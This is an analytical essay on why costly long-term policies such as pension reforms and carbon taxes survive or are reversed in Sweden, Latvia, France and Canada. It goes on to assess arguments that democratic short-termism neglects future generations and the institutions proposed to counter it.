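| Canada, consumer carbon charge (2019) | Growing, no recession | Fuel users, who received a rebate | October 2019, September 2021, April 2025 | Ended in April 2025 |

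### Sweden's pact

Swedish output fell in 1991, 1992 and 1993, and unemployment rose from about 2 percent to more than 8. The crisis made it urgent to fix an older problem with pensions, which rose with prices however slowly the economy grew. If the economy stagnated, pensions would take a growing share of workers' wages.

In 1991 the Swedish government set up a working group on pension reform with members from all seven parties in parliament, but left out the trade unions and pensioners' organisations. Five of the parties, which together held almost nine-tenths of the seats, agreed on a reform in early 1994, so voters who wanted to stop it had only small parties to turn to. Parliament approved the principles in June. In September the governing parties lost an election to the Social Democrats, who had also signed the agreement. Although many of their members disliked it, the Social Democrats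 passed the detailed laws in 1998, a few months before another election.

Under the new system, workers and employers pay 18.5 percent of pensionable earnings into the worker's account. Most of this money pays for current pensions, and the worker receives a credit that grows with average wages. At retirement, the pension depends on the size of the account and the life expectancy of people that age. In an invented example, a worker has built up 3 million kronor, which the system divides by 16 to give a pension of 187,500 kronor a year. If people live longer and the divisor rises to 17.5, the pension falls to about 171,000 kronor without politicians having to vote for the cut.

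The reform required little sacrifice from people who voted in 1994 and 1998. Contributions stayed at roughly their old level, and the new rules for calculating pensions did not affect anyone born before 1938. People born in 1938 received four-twentieths of their pension under the new rules, and this share rose by one-twentieth with each later birth year, until the new rules applied fully to people born in 1954 or later. By Jacobs's standard, much of this is delayed redistribution, like Thatcher's pension reform, because future pensioners bear most of the loss. The clearest investment is the 2.5 percent of earnings that goes into individual funds. Sweden's success is therefore better evidence of how to protect a long-term agreement than of whether voters will accept immediate losses.

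A harder test came after the 2008 financial crisis, when an automatic rule cut pensions by 3 percent in 2010, an election year, and by about 4 percent in 2011. The parties to the agreement had changed the formula beforehand to spread out the cuts, and the government lowered pensioners' income tax. But the parties kept the system, and the government stayed in office.

### Latvia's election after the cuts

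Latvia's government had taken over a large failing bank and could no longer borrow normally, so in December 2008 it agreed to a €7.5 billion rescue with the IMF, the European Union and several other governments. Valdis Dombrovskis became prime minister in March 2009, after the previous government collapsed. Output fell by about 14 percent that year, and unemployment reached about 20 percent in early 2010.

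Latvia's government cut public wages by roughly a quarter, closed hospitals and schools, and reduced benefits. Together with tax rises, these measures came to about 15 percent of GDP over several years, more than half of that in the first year. In return, the government promised to keep the currency fixed to the euro and eventually to join the euro. Many households had borrowed in euros, so a devaluation would have immediately raised their debts.

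Dombrovskis's alliance, Unity, still came first in the October 2010 election, with 33 of the 100 seats, although cross-country studies find that budget cuts in a slump usually reduce support for governments. Several circumstances may have helped Unity. Dombrovskis's party had been in opposition during the boom, so voters could blame others for the crash. The economy had also stopped shrinking by election day. The main opposition party drew most of its support from Russian speakers, and many ethnic Latvians would not consider voting for it.

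Dombrovskis stayed in office after a second election, held early in September 2011, only because he could form another coalition. His party, Unity, fell to 20 seats and third place. Latvia joined the euro, the government's main goal, in January 2014. By then its population had fallen from about 2.2 million in 2008 to 2 million, largely through emigration. Some of the people hurt most by the cuts had left before they could benefit from the recovery.

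Latvia's pensioners got one cut reversed through the courts rather than through an election. The government had reduced old-age pensions by 10 percent, and by 70 percent for pensioners who had jobs. In December 2009 the Constitutional Court struck down the reductions and ordered the state to pay the money back.

### France's two retreats

France raised fuel taxes in January 2018 by 7.6 cents a litre on diesel and about 4 cents on petrol, partly through a carbon tax due to rise every year. World oil prices also rose, so drivers' fuel costs went up by far more than the tax. The "yellow vest" protests began in November, and in early December the government cancelled the next increase, due in January 2019, while the economy was growing by more than 1.5 percent a year.

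The burden fell most heavily on people who had to drive long distances, especially outside the big cities. Poor households could get help with energy bills, but the government gave no general rebate and put most of the revenue into the ordinary budget. That same year, it replaced the wealth tax with a narrower tax on property. Protesters could therefore object to who was paying without objecting to climate policy.

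The 2023 pension reform went further before it stalled. It raised the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64, in steps of three months per birth year. It also required people born in 1965 or later to contribute for 172 quarters, or 43 years, to receive a full pension, according to *PLFSS pour 2026*, a note by the law firm CMS. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, opponents of the reform put the intended saving at €18 billion a year and argued that the government could have ended ineffective payroll tax breaks for employers instead.

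President Emmanuel Macron acted early in his term, as advisers on reform usually recommend, and the law came a year after his re-election in April 2022. But his allies had lost their majority in the lower house in June 2022, and the government used a constitutional power to pass the law without a final vote there. An early election in 2024 weakened them further. By October 2025 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, needed the Socialists, and according to The Connexion's *Table*, he used a suspension of the reform to gain their support against early no-confidence votes.

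Matignon (2025), the prime minister's office, announced that the suspension would last until January 2028, "after the 2027 presidential election". It also explained that parliament could not propose the suspension itself. Article 40 of the French constitution bars members of parliament from proposing measures that would worsen the public finances, so the government had to include the suspension in its own budget bill. Article 40 is meant to protect the budget from parliament, but it did not prevent the suspension because the government needed parliament's support to survive.

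The suspension of the pension reform will have little lasting effect on the size of the workforce if it is temporary. The retirement age is frozen at 62 years and 9 months, so people born between 1964 and 1968 can generally retire three months earlier than planned, or six months earlier if they were born in early 1965. Dauvin (2026), in *Réforme et suspension de la réforme des retraites*, estimates that the workforce will be about 88,000 smaller in 2030 than under the original schedule. But if the retirement age starts rising again in 2028, the reform will eventually add 602,000 people to the workforce, compared with 604,000 without the suspension.

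The cost is also small at first. The prime minister estimated it at €400 million in 2026 and €1.8 billion in 2027, according to Vermeillet's report for the Senate's finance committee, *L'essentiel sur… le projet de loi de finances pour 2026*. The 2027 figure is about 0.4 percent of French pension spending. Vermeillet expects the total cost to the public finances to be higher, because people who retire earlier pay less in contributions and income tax.

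It is very doubtful that the rise will resume. The Jerusalem Post's *France's Le Pen promises earlier retirement for many if she wins election* reports that Marine Le Pen, who leads the polls for the 2027 election, would scrap the reform. The Senate voted to restore it in November 2026, but Yehaiten's *Retraite à 64 ans* (2026) calls the vote largely symbolic because the government opposes it and the lower house is unlikely to agree. Dauvin suggests that political uncertainty could lead people to retire early as a precaution, even on a lower pension. RTL's *70.000 néo-retraités supplémentaires* (2026) reports that the head of the main pension fund expected nearly 70,000 extra retirements in 2026 because of the suspension.

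### The French fund that nobody defended

France had also tried to save for its pensions, creating a reserve fund in 2001 to help pay for the retirement of the baby-boom generation. Vermeillet recounts that the fund was supposed to reach €150 billion but never did. A 2010 law, passed soon after the financial crisis, required the fund to pay €2.1 billion a year towards social security debt, most of which came from health insurance deficits. The fund's assets have almost halved over the past ten years.

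The government took money set aside for the future and used it to pay off past deficits. This is a clearer case of short-termism in bad times than either of the reversals that involved street protests. Large crowds did protest against the same 2010 law, but mainly because it raised the retirement age from 60 to 62.

Le Pen now proposes a new pension fund of €900 billion, built up from €12 billion a year of existing employer contributions. At a return of 5 percent, the middle of the range she hopes for, the fund would take about 32 years to reach that size, or roughly six presidential terms. As proposed, it is a policy investment, even though the same plan lets people retire earlier. But a later government could easily spend the money, as the history of the reserve fund shows.

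### Canada's rebate

Canada's federal carbon charge began in April 2019 in four provinces that had no adequate system of their own, and later spread to others. It started at 20 Canadian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, or about 4 cents a litre of petrol, and reached 80 dollars, or nearly 18 cents a litre, in 2024. The government promised lower emissions and returned about 90 percent of the proceeds to households. By 2024 a family of four in Ontario received 1,120 dollars a year, regardless of how much it spent on fuel.

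The Parliamentary Budget Officer, an independent watchdog, found that most households received more from the rebate than they paid through the charge. So most voters in these provinces had a financial reason to keep the policy, if they looked only at the charge and the rebate. The watchdog's estimates of the wider economic cost were less favourable, and it had to correct them in 2024 because they mistakenly included the carbon price on industry.

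The rebate still didn't win much support. Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues surveyed Canadians as the policy came in and found that many didn't know they had received a rebate, or underestimated it. Ignorance was only part of the problem, because telling people how much they were getting did not raise support, and it made Conservative voters more likely to think they were losing money. Drivers see the price of petrol every week, while the rebate came first as a tax credit and later as a deposit four times a year.

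Canada's Liberal government won the 2019 and 2021 elections with the carbon charge in place, and raised it in April 2020, during the pandemic recession. The opposition Conservatives included a consumer carbon price in their own 2021 platform, but dropped it under their next leader, Pierre Poilievre, who campaigned to "axe the tax" as inflation reached 8 percent in 2022. The Liberals then undermined their own case in 2023 by exempting home heating oil, which people use mainly in the Atlantic provinces. This gave other Canadians reason to ask why they were still paying.

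Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and immediately set the charge to zero from 1 April, but kept the carbon price on large industrial emitters. Canada was not in recession, but income per person had been weak for two years and the United States was threatening tariffs. The Liberals won the election on 28 April. The tariffs and the change of leader had changed the campaign so much that nobody can say how many votes the repeal won.

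Households got the benefit of the repeal before its cost. Petrol became cheaper on 1 April, and a last rebate arrived on 22 April, six days before the vote. Families didn't miss a rebate until the summer. Unlike a government introducing a carbon price, one abolishing it doesn't have to persuade voters to wait for the benefits.

### Does sharing power protect a policy?

Sweden's agreement lasted through several changes of government, and Andersson and Lindvall (2018), in *Crises, Investments, and Political Institutions*, offer a reason why sharing power should help. In their model, two parties disagree about policy but both want it to be of high quality. The party in office can accept lower quality now in return for higher quality later, but it has only an even chance of still being in power by then. A party that governs alone will invest only if

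benefit ≥ 2 × cost / (2 − α²)

where α measures how far apart the two parties are, from 0 (they want the same thing) to 1 (they want opposite things). Suppose the cost is 20. If the parties agree, any benefit of at least 20 is enough. At α = 0.5 the benefit has to be about 23, and at α = 1 it has to be 40. At that extreme, as in Alesina and Tabellini's model of debt, a party counts only the half of cases in which it stays in power.

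In this model, the parties always make the investment if both must approve every decision. The proposing party can keep a larger share of the gain and still leave the other better off than before.

The model assumes that the benefit always arrives once the government has paid for it. It can therefore explain why a party governing alone might never start an investment, but not why its successor might abolish one. Sharing power should also protect policies from repeal, because nobody can repeal them without the consent of the parties that agreed to them. This is consistent with the policy's survival in Sweden and its reversal in Canada, where the Liberals never secured a lasting agreement with the party most likely to replace them.

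In France, however, the need to share power helped end the rise in the pension age. The Socialists could not repeal the reform themselves, but they could threaten to bring down a government that needed their support. They had never agreed to the reform and had no reason to protect it. A pact seems to protect a policy only if it includes the parties that later governments will depend on, and those parties are hard to predict in a fragmented parliament.

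Andersson and Lindvall expect single-party governments to do better than coalitions in most crises that require large changes. A party in a coalition may refuse an emergency measure because its partner could later block the measure's repeal. Latvia does not fit this prediction well, because a coalition there made one of the largest budget adjustments in Europe. In the model, though, a coalition can still act if the damage from doing nothing is great enough, and Latvia's lenders could threaten a great deal of damage. The fear that emergency measures will become permanent was also reasonable. Latvia raised its standard rate of value-added tax, a tax on consumption, from 18 to 21 percent in January 2009 and has never returned it to 18.

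Coalitions are also supposed to protect parties by spreading the blame, and Latvia's experience partly supports this. The Union of Greens and Farmers stayed in the government throughout the cuts and gained seats in 2010. The People's Party, which had led the government during the boom, left the coalition in March 2010, seven months before the election. It ran in an alliance that won only 8 seats, down from the combined 33 its two main parties had won in 2006. If voters were assigning blame, they seem to have blamed the People's Party more for the boom than for the cuts.

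### Paying the losers

*Reform capacity* is the political scientist Johannes Lindvall's term for a government's ability to adopt and carry out changes that benefit society as a whole. His book *Reform Capacity* describes how a government with concentrated power can achieve this by ignoring the people who lose from a reform, while one that has to share power can do so by compensating them. Suppose a reform brings one group £100 million and costs another £60 million. If the winners pay the losers £70 million, the winners still gain £30 million and the losers gain £10 million.

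People who lose from a reform have to believe that the payments compensating them will continue. *Power Sharing and Reform Capacity* (Lindvall, 2010) argues that a country's ability to reform depends less on how many parties can block a change than on whether they can make promises that last. One condition for such promises is that the government making the reform controls every policy in the deal.

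Sweden compensated some of the people who lost from its pension reform. The old rules based pensions on a worker's best 15 years of earnings, which protected people who had worked part-time or taken years off, many of them mothers. The new rules count a whole career, so the state agreed to pay contributions for parents of young children. SNS's *Six Obstacles for Political Reforms*, a summary of a report by Lindvall, says that Swedish parties have to reach broad agreements and that almost every major reform hurts some party's voters, which is why compensation matters.

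In Lindvall's theory, compensation is part of a bargain among people who can block a reform. Canada's rebate compensated most households in full and still failed, but it went to individual voters, and neither the Conservatives nor the provincial premiers who opposed the charge gained anything from it. The federal government also didn't control every relevant policy, and several provinces fought the law up to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 2021. The rebate's failure is therefore better evidence against the idea that paying voters will make them defend a policy than against Lindvall's idea that compensating organised opponents will make them accept it.

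Compensation may also outlast the reform it was meant to make acceptable. The French suspension froze only the two unpopular parts of the 2023 law, the higher retirement age and the longer contribution period. Vermeillet wants to keep the accompanying measures for poor pensioners and women, so these could remain after the savings have gone. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Lindvall's own project found that bargaining over compensation can create political problems.

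Latvia compensated hardly anyone and still completed its cuts, so compensation isn't always necessary. But Latvia's lenders gave its government a reason to ignore the people who lost out, and most governments don't have such a reason.

### Slow starts and early benefits

Phasing in a policy makes the first step less painful and gives people time to adjust, but it also gives opponents years to stop it. France planned to raise its retirement age by 24 months, but the government froze the increase after 9. Canada raised its carbon charge every April, and each increase gave the opposition a new reason to attack it. Latvia made most of its cuts in the first year, and the worst was over by the next election.

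Sweden phased in its reform over 16 birth years without this problem, probably because no party that could lead a government wanted to stop it. France's slower 2014 reform also caused less anger. That law, passed under the Socialist minister Marisol Touraine, gradually raised the contribution period to 172 quarters without changing the minimum retirement age. The 2023 law reached 172 quarters eight birth years sooner. Yehaiten reports that Pierre Moscovici, a former head of France's national audit office, considers the 2014 method less brutal and would return to it. But a slower reform saves less money while it is phased in, and Moscovici expects the pension deficit to grow from €6 billion now to between €30 billion and €40 billion by 2050.

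Early benefits are meant to give voters something to set against a policy's cost before the next election. In Canada, families claimed their first rebate on their 2018 tax returns, so many received it before they had paid much of the charge, but many families didn't notice it. In Latvia, the early benefit was economic recovery, which was easy to notice, although the cuts may not have caused it. Sweden's reform lasted even though it offered voters almost no early benefit.

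### Waiting for a better economy

Furceri and colleagues advise governments to reform early in the term and when the economy is strong. Their advice is about market liberalisation, but it sounds just as sensible for a carbon price or a pension reform. The cases in France and Canada seem to contradict it. Canadian unemployment was below 6 percent when the carbon charge began, one of the lowest rates in decades, and France raised its pension age early in the president's term and outside a recession.

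One reason may be that long-term policies outlast economic expansions. A government can pass a law when the economy is strong, but it can't ensure that the economy will still be strong when people have to pay. Canada's carbon charge began when inflation was about 2 percent and became a major political issue after inflation had reached 8 percent. France now has to budget with growth forecast at just 0.4 percent in 2026 and 0.6 percent in 2027. Good timing may be enough for a market reform that costs most at the start, but a charge that rises every year also has to survive the next downturn.

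The policies that survived may have been helped by the slumps in which they were adopted. A visible emergency gave Swedish parties a reason to negotiate and Latvian voters a reason to think that cuts were unavoidable. France faced no such emergency when it raised its pension age in 2023, and opponents could argue that there were other ways to pay for pensions.

### What four countries cannot prove

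These cases were chosen because their outcomes were known and different, so they can't show how often costly policies survive. They also differ in several ways at once. Sweden had a cross-party pact, but also delayed costs, strong growth in the late 1990s and high trust in government. With only two survivors and three reversals to compare, any of these could be why Sweden's policy survived.

Different cases would have suggested different lessons about timing, because some costly policies introduced close to a recession lasted for years. In 2010, with France barely out of recession, Nicolas Sarkozy's government raised the retirement age from 60 to 62. He lost the presidency in 2012, but his successor, François Hollande, kept the rise to 62 except for some people who had started work young, who could again retire at 60. The Canadian province of British Columbia introduced its own carbon tax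 in July 2008, just before a recession. The opposition campaigned against the tax in the 2009 election and lost. The province kept the tax until April 2025, when it ended it the same day the federal charge fell to zero.

The French 2010 reform is especially hard to explain simply. The government pushed it through without a cross-party pact, in a weak economy and against mass protests, yet it outlasted the presidency of the man who passed it. Perhaps his successor was glad that someone else had taken the blame. An opposition party may campaign against a costly policy and still prefer to inherit it, because repealing it would mean finding the money somewhere else.

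## Is this a failure of democracy?

A government that drops a costly policy because voters dislike it is doing what elections encourage it to do. Anyone who calls this a failure of democracy has to show that the result is wrong by some standard other than what today's voters want. Four arguments for that conclusion make a good case that elected governments neglect some people and some kinds of harm. The case for replacing democracy is much weaker, because the non-democratic governments that have existed seem to look after the future less well. Milder remedies have a mixed record, since several countries have set up bodies to represent future generations and then closed them.

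### People who cannot vote yet

Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, gives presentism a narrower meaning than most writers do: a bias in the laws towards present generations and against future ones. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who have to live under a law should have a voice in making it.
2. People who are not yet born will have to live under many of today's laws.
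3. They can't vote, and no extension of the franchise can include them.
4. So even a well-run democracy denies a voice to people who should have one.

Thompson traces presentism, the bias toward the present, to four features of democracy. People prefer benefits that come soon, and elected governments respond to them. Representatives are supposed to trust citizens' own judgment of how a law affects them, and only living citizens can give that judgment. Politicians hold office for a few years and want results within that time. Older voters are numerous, so laws favour them over children. None of these features depends on the state of the economy, so presentism gives a reason to expect too little investment every year, but not to expect even less in a recession.

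One reply is that present governments can't rule over future people, because future people can repeal any law they inherit. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) attributes this view to the philosopher Ludvig Beckman. The argument works well for a retirement age, which French voters in 2060 can set wherever they like, but it works poorly for a depleted aquifer, because repealing a law doesn't restore the water.

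The argument could instead rest on the idea that everyone a decision *affects* should have a say in it, but that version faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A carbon price changes where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they have. After a century or so, the people alive would be different individuals from those who would have lived without it. Someone born into the hotter world can't complain that a carbon price would have made her better off, because with one she would never have existed. Most people still think ruining the climate is wrong, but it is hard to describe that wrong as harm to particular people who lacked a vote.

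A more practical reply is that future people will probably be richer, so they have a weak claim on the money of poorer people today. Thompson answers that more wealth and knowledge may not make up for massive and irreversible damage. The argument from future wealth is stronger in a temporary slump, when people are unusually poor compared with those who will come later, and weaker under stagnation, when the next generation may be no richer.

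People value democracy partly because voters know their own problems and can punish leaders who ignore them. Caney points out in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term* that if these are its advantages, we should expect democracy to serve people less well when they can't take part.

### People who will live to regret it

Caney thinks short-sighted governments wrong both future generations, who are entitled to a quality of life no lower than the one we claim for ourselves, and people already alive, by sacrificing what they will need later in life. He calls both wrongs "harmful short-termism", but he doesn't object to short-term goals as such. A government should focus on immediate needs when, for example, it sends boats to a flooded town.

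The argument that short-term policymaking wrongs living people does not depend on controversial premises about the unborn. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens' interests over their whole lives, but elections reward governments for benefits that arrive within a few years, so governments are liable to fail the people who elect them. Caney's examples include the British health service. In 2017 a House of Lords committee described a "historic political failure to take a long-term approach" to health and social care. Pension reform, flood barriers and water pipes are mostly examples too, since a voter who is 30 today can expect to need all three.

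Thompson treats this as a different and easier problem, a failure of prudence rather than morality. The people who pay are largely the people who benefit, so a politician can appeal to their self-interest. In an unpromising example quoted by Caney, Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, reportedly refused in 1981 to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem in 2010", meaning the future cost of public pensions. Yet in 1983, with unemployment above 10 percent, Reagan signed a pension reform that Jacobs counts as a large investment. It helped that the pension fund was by then close to running out of money, which made the problem immediate.

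One could also argue that an electorate, like an individual adult, is entitled to save too little. That may be fair to voters who rejected the investment, but it is less fair to those who supported it and to voters' children.

### Voters who blame the wrong policy

Elections improve policy only if votes reflect, at least in part, which policies worked. In *Structural Reforms and Elections*, voters seemed to blame reforms for recessions the reforms had mostly not caused. If politicians learn from this, they will avoid good policies as well as bad ones. The problem would then be how elections guide governments, and better-intentioned politicians wouldn't fix it.

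Defenders of democracy often answer that a crowd can be right even when most of its members know little. The best-known version of this argument is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose each voter has a 55 percent chance of judging a policy correctly, and voters make their mistakes independently. The majority among 101 voters is then right about 84 percent of the time, and the majority among 1,001 voters about 99.9 percent.

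The same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a recession lowers each voter's chance of being right from 55 to 45 percent, the majority of 101 is right only 16 percent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 almost never. Voters' mistakes also aren't independent when everybody is living through the same slump. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that most voters reach even 50 percent on many important questions, and add that the right answer often isn't on the ballot.

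A better reply is that voters may mislead politicians about the policy without doing much damage. If they punish a reform too much in a slump and reward it too much in a boom, a sensible government waits for the boom, and the country gets the reform a few years late. Under stagnation, it may never get the reform because no boom arrives. The evidence also covers only market liberalisation, and the study found no significant difference between recessions and booms in advanced economies. Voters who punish budget cuts in a slump may well be right about the harm. As a charge against democracy in general, this argument looks like the weakest of the four.

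### Harm that a later vote cannot undo

A large part of the case for elections is that they let democracies correct their mistakes. But some harms persist even after the policy that caused them is corrected. If politicians win votes by delaying action, and the delay causes such a harm, voting them out at the next election will not undo it.

Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, argues in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026) that most of economics is about mistakes a country can recover from, such as a bad law or a recession. Human extinction is the extreme exception, because no later generation could repair the damage. He cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which, on some assumptions, spending 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk of extinction from advanced AI is worthwhile even if future generations are given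 no weight.

Less dramatic harms can also last a very long time. According to Barrett and Schmidt, most of the carbon dioxide emitted today will leave the atmosphere within 200 years, but the remaining 20 to 35 percent can stay for thousands of years longer. A country that postpones its carbon price until after a recession can't take back what it emits in the meantime.

For most policy investments, though, a short delay does limited damage. Suppose a town has a 1 percent chance of a serious flood each year. If the government postpones building a flood barrier by three years, there is about a 3 percent chance of a serious flood during the delay. Waiting can even be wise, since building a barrier in the wrong place is also irreversible. But each postponement can lead to another. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one serious flood rises to about 26 percent, even if no single government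 takes more than a small risk.

It is also unclear how much elections are to blame for this. Leigh notes that unborn people can't vote, but that they also can't bargain or buy insurance, so markets neglect them too. He also points out that every country benefits from the precautions of others. This gives dictatorships as well as democracies a reason to let other countries pay for them.

### Should democracy be a requirement of justice?

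Porter and Gibbons draw the most radical conclusion from arguments like these. They start from a question posed by the American philosopher John Rawls: what principles would people choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it or which generation they belonged to? Rawls thought people would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote per person.

Porter and Gibbons think such people would worry a great deal about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent collapse into something like worldwide tyranny. Nobody would want earlier generations to have followed principles that made such a catastrophe harder to prevent. But ignorant or irrational voters and short-sighted politicians make it doubtful that democracy always minimizes this risk, and no one knows which system would. So people choosing principles have a reason not to require democracy,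 and to allow what Porter and Gibbons call political experimentalism.

Porter and Gibbons have in mind experiments that would keep every other liberty Rawls defends, such as freedom of conscience, not military coups. A country might try epistocracy, which gives better-informed people more political power, or lottocracy, which chooses lawmakers by lot so that they don't need to win elections. Porter and Gibbons don't claim that either would do better. They also call their reason significant but not necessarily decisive, since they leave aside other arguments for democracy, such as its importance for people's self-respect.

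Barrett and Schmidt report John Halstead's argument that nearly all major theories of democracy allow outcomes to override fair procedures when the stakes are high enough. If so, the question is whether the doubt about democracy is strong enough to act on.

Porter and Gibbons compare people choosing a political system to a man at a racecourse who sees a horse limp past with three of its legs in casts. He hasn't seen the other horses, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win every race. The comparison leaves out past results, which mostly favour democracy, the horse in casts. Hardly any institution *always* minimises a risk, so the same doubt would also count against requiring almost any other institution. Porter and Gibbons accept some of this, and say that if other liberties hinder the prevention of existential risk, there may be reason to reject them as requirements too. Many readers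 will take that as a sign that the argument is flawed.

An experiment should also be easy to stop. Voters can elect someone to repeal a carbon tax they think was a mistake, but if they give up their equal vote, they may not be able to vote to get it back. Barrett and Schmidt raise this worry about governments that claim emergency powers for the sake of the future, because a permanent emergency invites abuse and could lock in bad values for a very long time. Anyone moved by the argument from irreversible harm should be especially wary of constitutional changes that can't be undone.

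Leaving these decisions to experts may not help either. Anyone would struggle to predict what will help people a century from now. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that if experts are barely better at it than everyone else, society gains more from a large, varied group of decision-makers than from a small group of experts.

An argument about extinction doesn't easily apply to ordinary economic downturns. Porter and Gibbons suggest that other grave risks, such as war and climate change, might also justify changes to Rawls's theory. They don't claim this about pension deficits, and a deficit would have to be very large to justify taking away anyone's vote.

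### Have non-democracies done better?

Singapore is the usual example of a far-sighted government that voters couldn't easily remove. Economists call the idea the Lee thesis, after Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for decades. It holds that a ruler who is safe from the electorate can accept costs now for growth later. An openDemocracy article objects that admirers of benign dictatorship pick the best policies of China and Singapore and ignore the record of countries such as Saudi Arabia, Russia and Cambodia.

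Autocracies have often had the fastest growth, but also some of the worst. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) uses data on more than 180 states and territories going back to 1789 and finds that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. If the successful autocracies grew quickly because their rulers cared about people's long-term welfare, they should also have unusually good schools and health care.

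*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) tested this in more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. It combined six indicators into a score for what it calls long-term benevolence. Three measure whether public money goes to public goods or to favoured groups, how equally people receive basic education, and how equally they receive basic health care. The other three measure whether leaders give reasons for important changes, appeal to the common good, and respect counterarguments when they make decisions. The score captures what the six indicators have in common, which is about two-thirds of their total variation.

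Democracies scored higher on the wider score in every decade. After allowing for differences such as geography, religion and legal history, the gap exceeded 0.85 standard deviations in every decade and one standard deviation in four of the six. In the 2010s, Singapore was the only autocracy among the top 20 countries, and Paraguay was the only democracy among the bottom 20. For any given score, the share of democracies that reached it was at least as large as the share of autocracies. Autocracy was therefore a gamble on growth, but it made a good result on the wider score less likely. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast-growing autocracies probably grew because growth suited the regime.

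The obvious objection is that giving reasons and respecting counterarguments are close to being part of democracy, so democracies were bound to score well. Millemaci and colleagues left out any indicator that their source uses to classify regimes, and most of their results hold with a smaller set, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. The score is also not a direct measure of policy investment, though the two are linked. When a country's score rose by one point, public investment was about half a percent of GDP higher in the following five years, after allowing for the country's earlier investment.

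Barrett and Schmidt mention another measure, the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which compares how far governments' policies favour the long term. It too has a strong positive correlation with democracy. But democracy may not be the cause, because rich, well-run countries may be more likely to become and stay democratic. Millemaci and colleagues tried to account for this by using historical influences on democracy, such as how suitable the land was for irrigation. They still found a positive effect, but they warn that the method has serious weaknesses.

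Hard times probably don't make autocracy preferable. The Loop's *Playing the long game* argues that autocracies are much more likely to have economic crises. Rulers who could force through an unpopular but useful reform often don't want to, and some have advisers who are afraid to disagree with them. Gokmen and colleagues found that autocracies were the ones that reversed market reforms after financial crises. But the benevolence scores are averages over whole decades, so they can't show how either kind of government treats the future when unemployment is high.

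Porter and Gibbons reply that most existing non-democracies are authoritarian, so their failures are weak evidence of how a liberal country that chose its lawmakers by lot would perform. They also suspect that democracies do better because of their liberal institutions, not their elections. They cite research by Stefan Wurster that finds democracies have an advantage in environmental policy at most on problems that are local or technically easy. This is a reasonable defence of trying new systems on a small scale, but it isn't evidence that any of them would work.

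### Institutions that speak for the future

Most critics of short-termism want to repair democracy rather than replace it. Barrett and Schmidt defend institutional longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a key moral priority in designing institutions. They think this is easier to defend than the same demand on individuals. One person's sacrifice may achieve nothing, but a state can make everybody contribute, and we don't expect public officials to put their own friends and family first when they make policy.

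Tyler John and William MacAskill set out four such reforms in a chapter of *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021):

- **Research institutes** inside government that report on long-term trends and choose their own subjects.
- **Futures assemblies** of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who serve for about two years and advise on behalf of future generations.
- **Posterity impact statements**, which would make lawmakers publish the long-run effects of their bills, much as builders already have to assess environmental effects.
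- **A second chamber** of parliament for future generations, which would have to approve every law.

The pensions of the chamber's members would depend on how a later chamber judged their work decades afterwards, and that chamber's pensions would depend on the judgment of the one after it. Each generation of lawmakers would then have a selfish reason to please the next. John and MacAskill present this as speculation, and nothing like it exists, though weaker bodies have been tried.

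| Body | Years | Main role | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | 1972–1995 | Research for Congress | Closed by a new majority in Congress |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | From 1993 | Reports and debate in parliament | Outlasted many changes of government |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | Advice to government | Closed by a new government |
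| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Examined bills and could delay them | Abandoned after its first term |
| Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2011 | Investigated complaints and challenged officials | Reduced to a deputy's post after a new party won power |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | From 2015 law | Advice and reviews of public bodies | No change of governing party in its first ten years |

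John and MacAskill conclude from Hungary and Israel that powerful bodies are too partisan to survive a change of government, and that reformers should begin with modest ones. But the American office and the British commission had no power to block anything, and new majorities closed them too. Congress closed the American office in 1995 even though 91 percent of congressional staff in a 1990 study had called its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis credits its studies of synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion.

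Finland's committee may have lasted so long because its members are members of parliament from across the parties, so an incoming government already has members on it. Sweden's pension agreement had the same advantage. The trade-off is that the committee can do little more than study and discuss. Caney calls its remit quite limited and would like a version that could examine every government policy and propose amendments.

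The Welsh commissioner's best-known campaign was against an investment, a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport. The Welsh government dropped the project in 2019, but the first minister gave its cost and the environmental damage as reasons, so it is hard to say how much she contributed. The case does show that a duty to future generations doesn't determine which projects they will need. Porter and Gibbons similarly warn that ombudsmen in general might replace ignorant short-termism with ignorant long-termism. They are more favourable to randomly chosen assemblies, whose members have time to listen to experts. Ireland's assembly led to the referendum that ended the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and it shaped the national climate plan. However, a government can ignore assemblies that only advise, though doing so does some damage to its reputation.

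Thompson would give these bodies a narrower role. He argues that reserving seats in parliament for future generations wouldn't work, because those members would have no real voters to answer to and any number of seats would be arbitrary. He prefers independent trustees or citizens' assemblies that protect future people's ability to govern themselves and leave other decisions to those people. This avoids guessing what people will want in 2150, but it would do little to get a flood barrier built, since a town that floods can still govern itself democratically.

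### Would any of them hold in a downturn?

Recessions haven't usually been the direct cause of these bodies closing. Finland set up its committee in 1993, during a depression that pushed unemployment above 15 percent. Hungary's commissioner kept the post through the deep recession of 2009 and lost it after the 2010 election. The Israeli and American bodies closed while their countries' economies were growing. The British commission is the clearest example of a closure linked to bad economic times, because the government that closed it was cutting spending after the financial crisis. Changes of government explain more of the closures, but voters are more likely to remove a government in bad times, so a recession can still lead to a closure indirectly.

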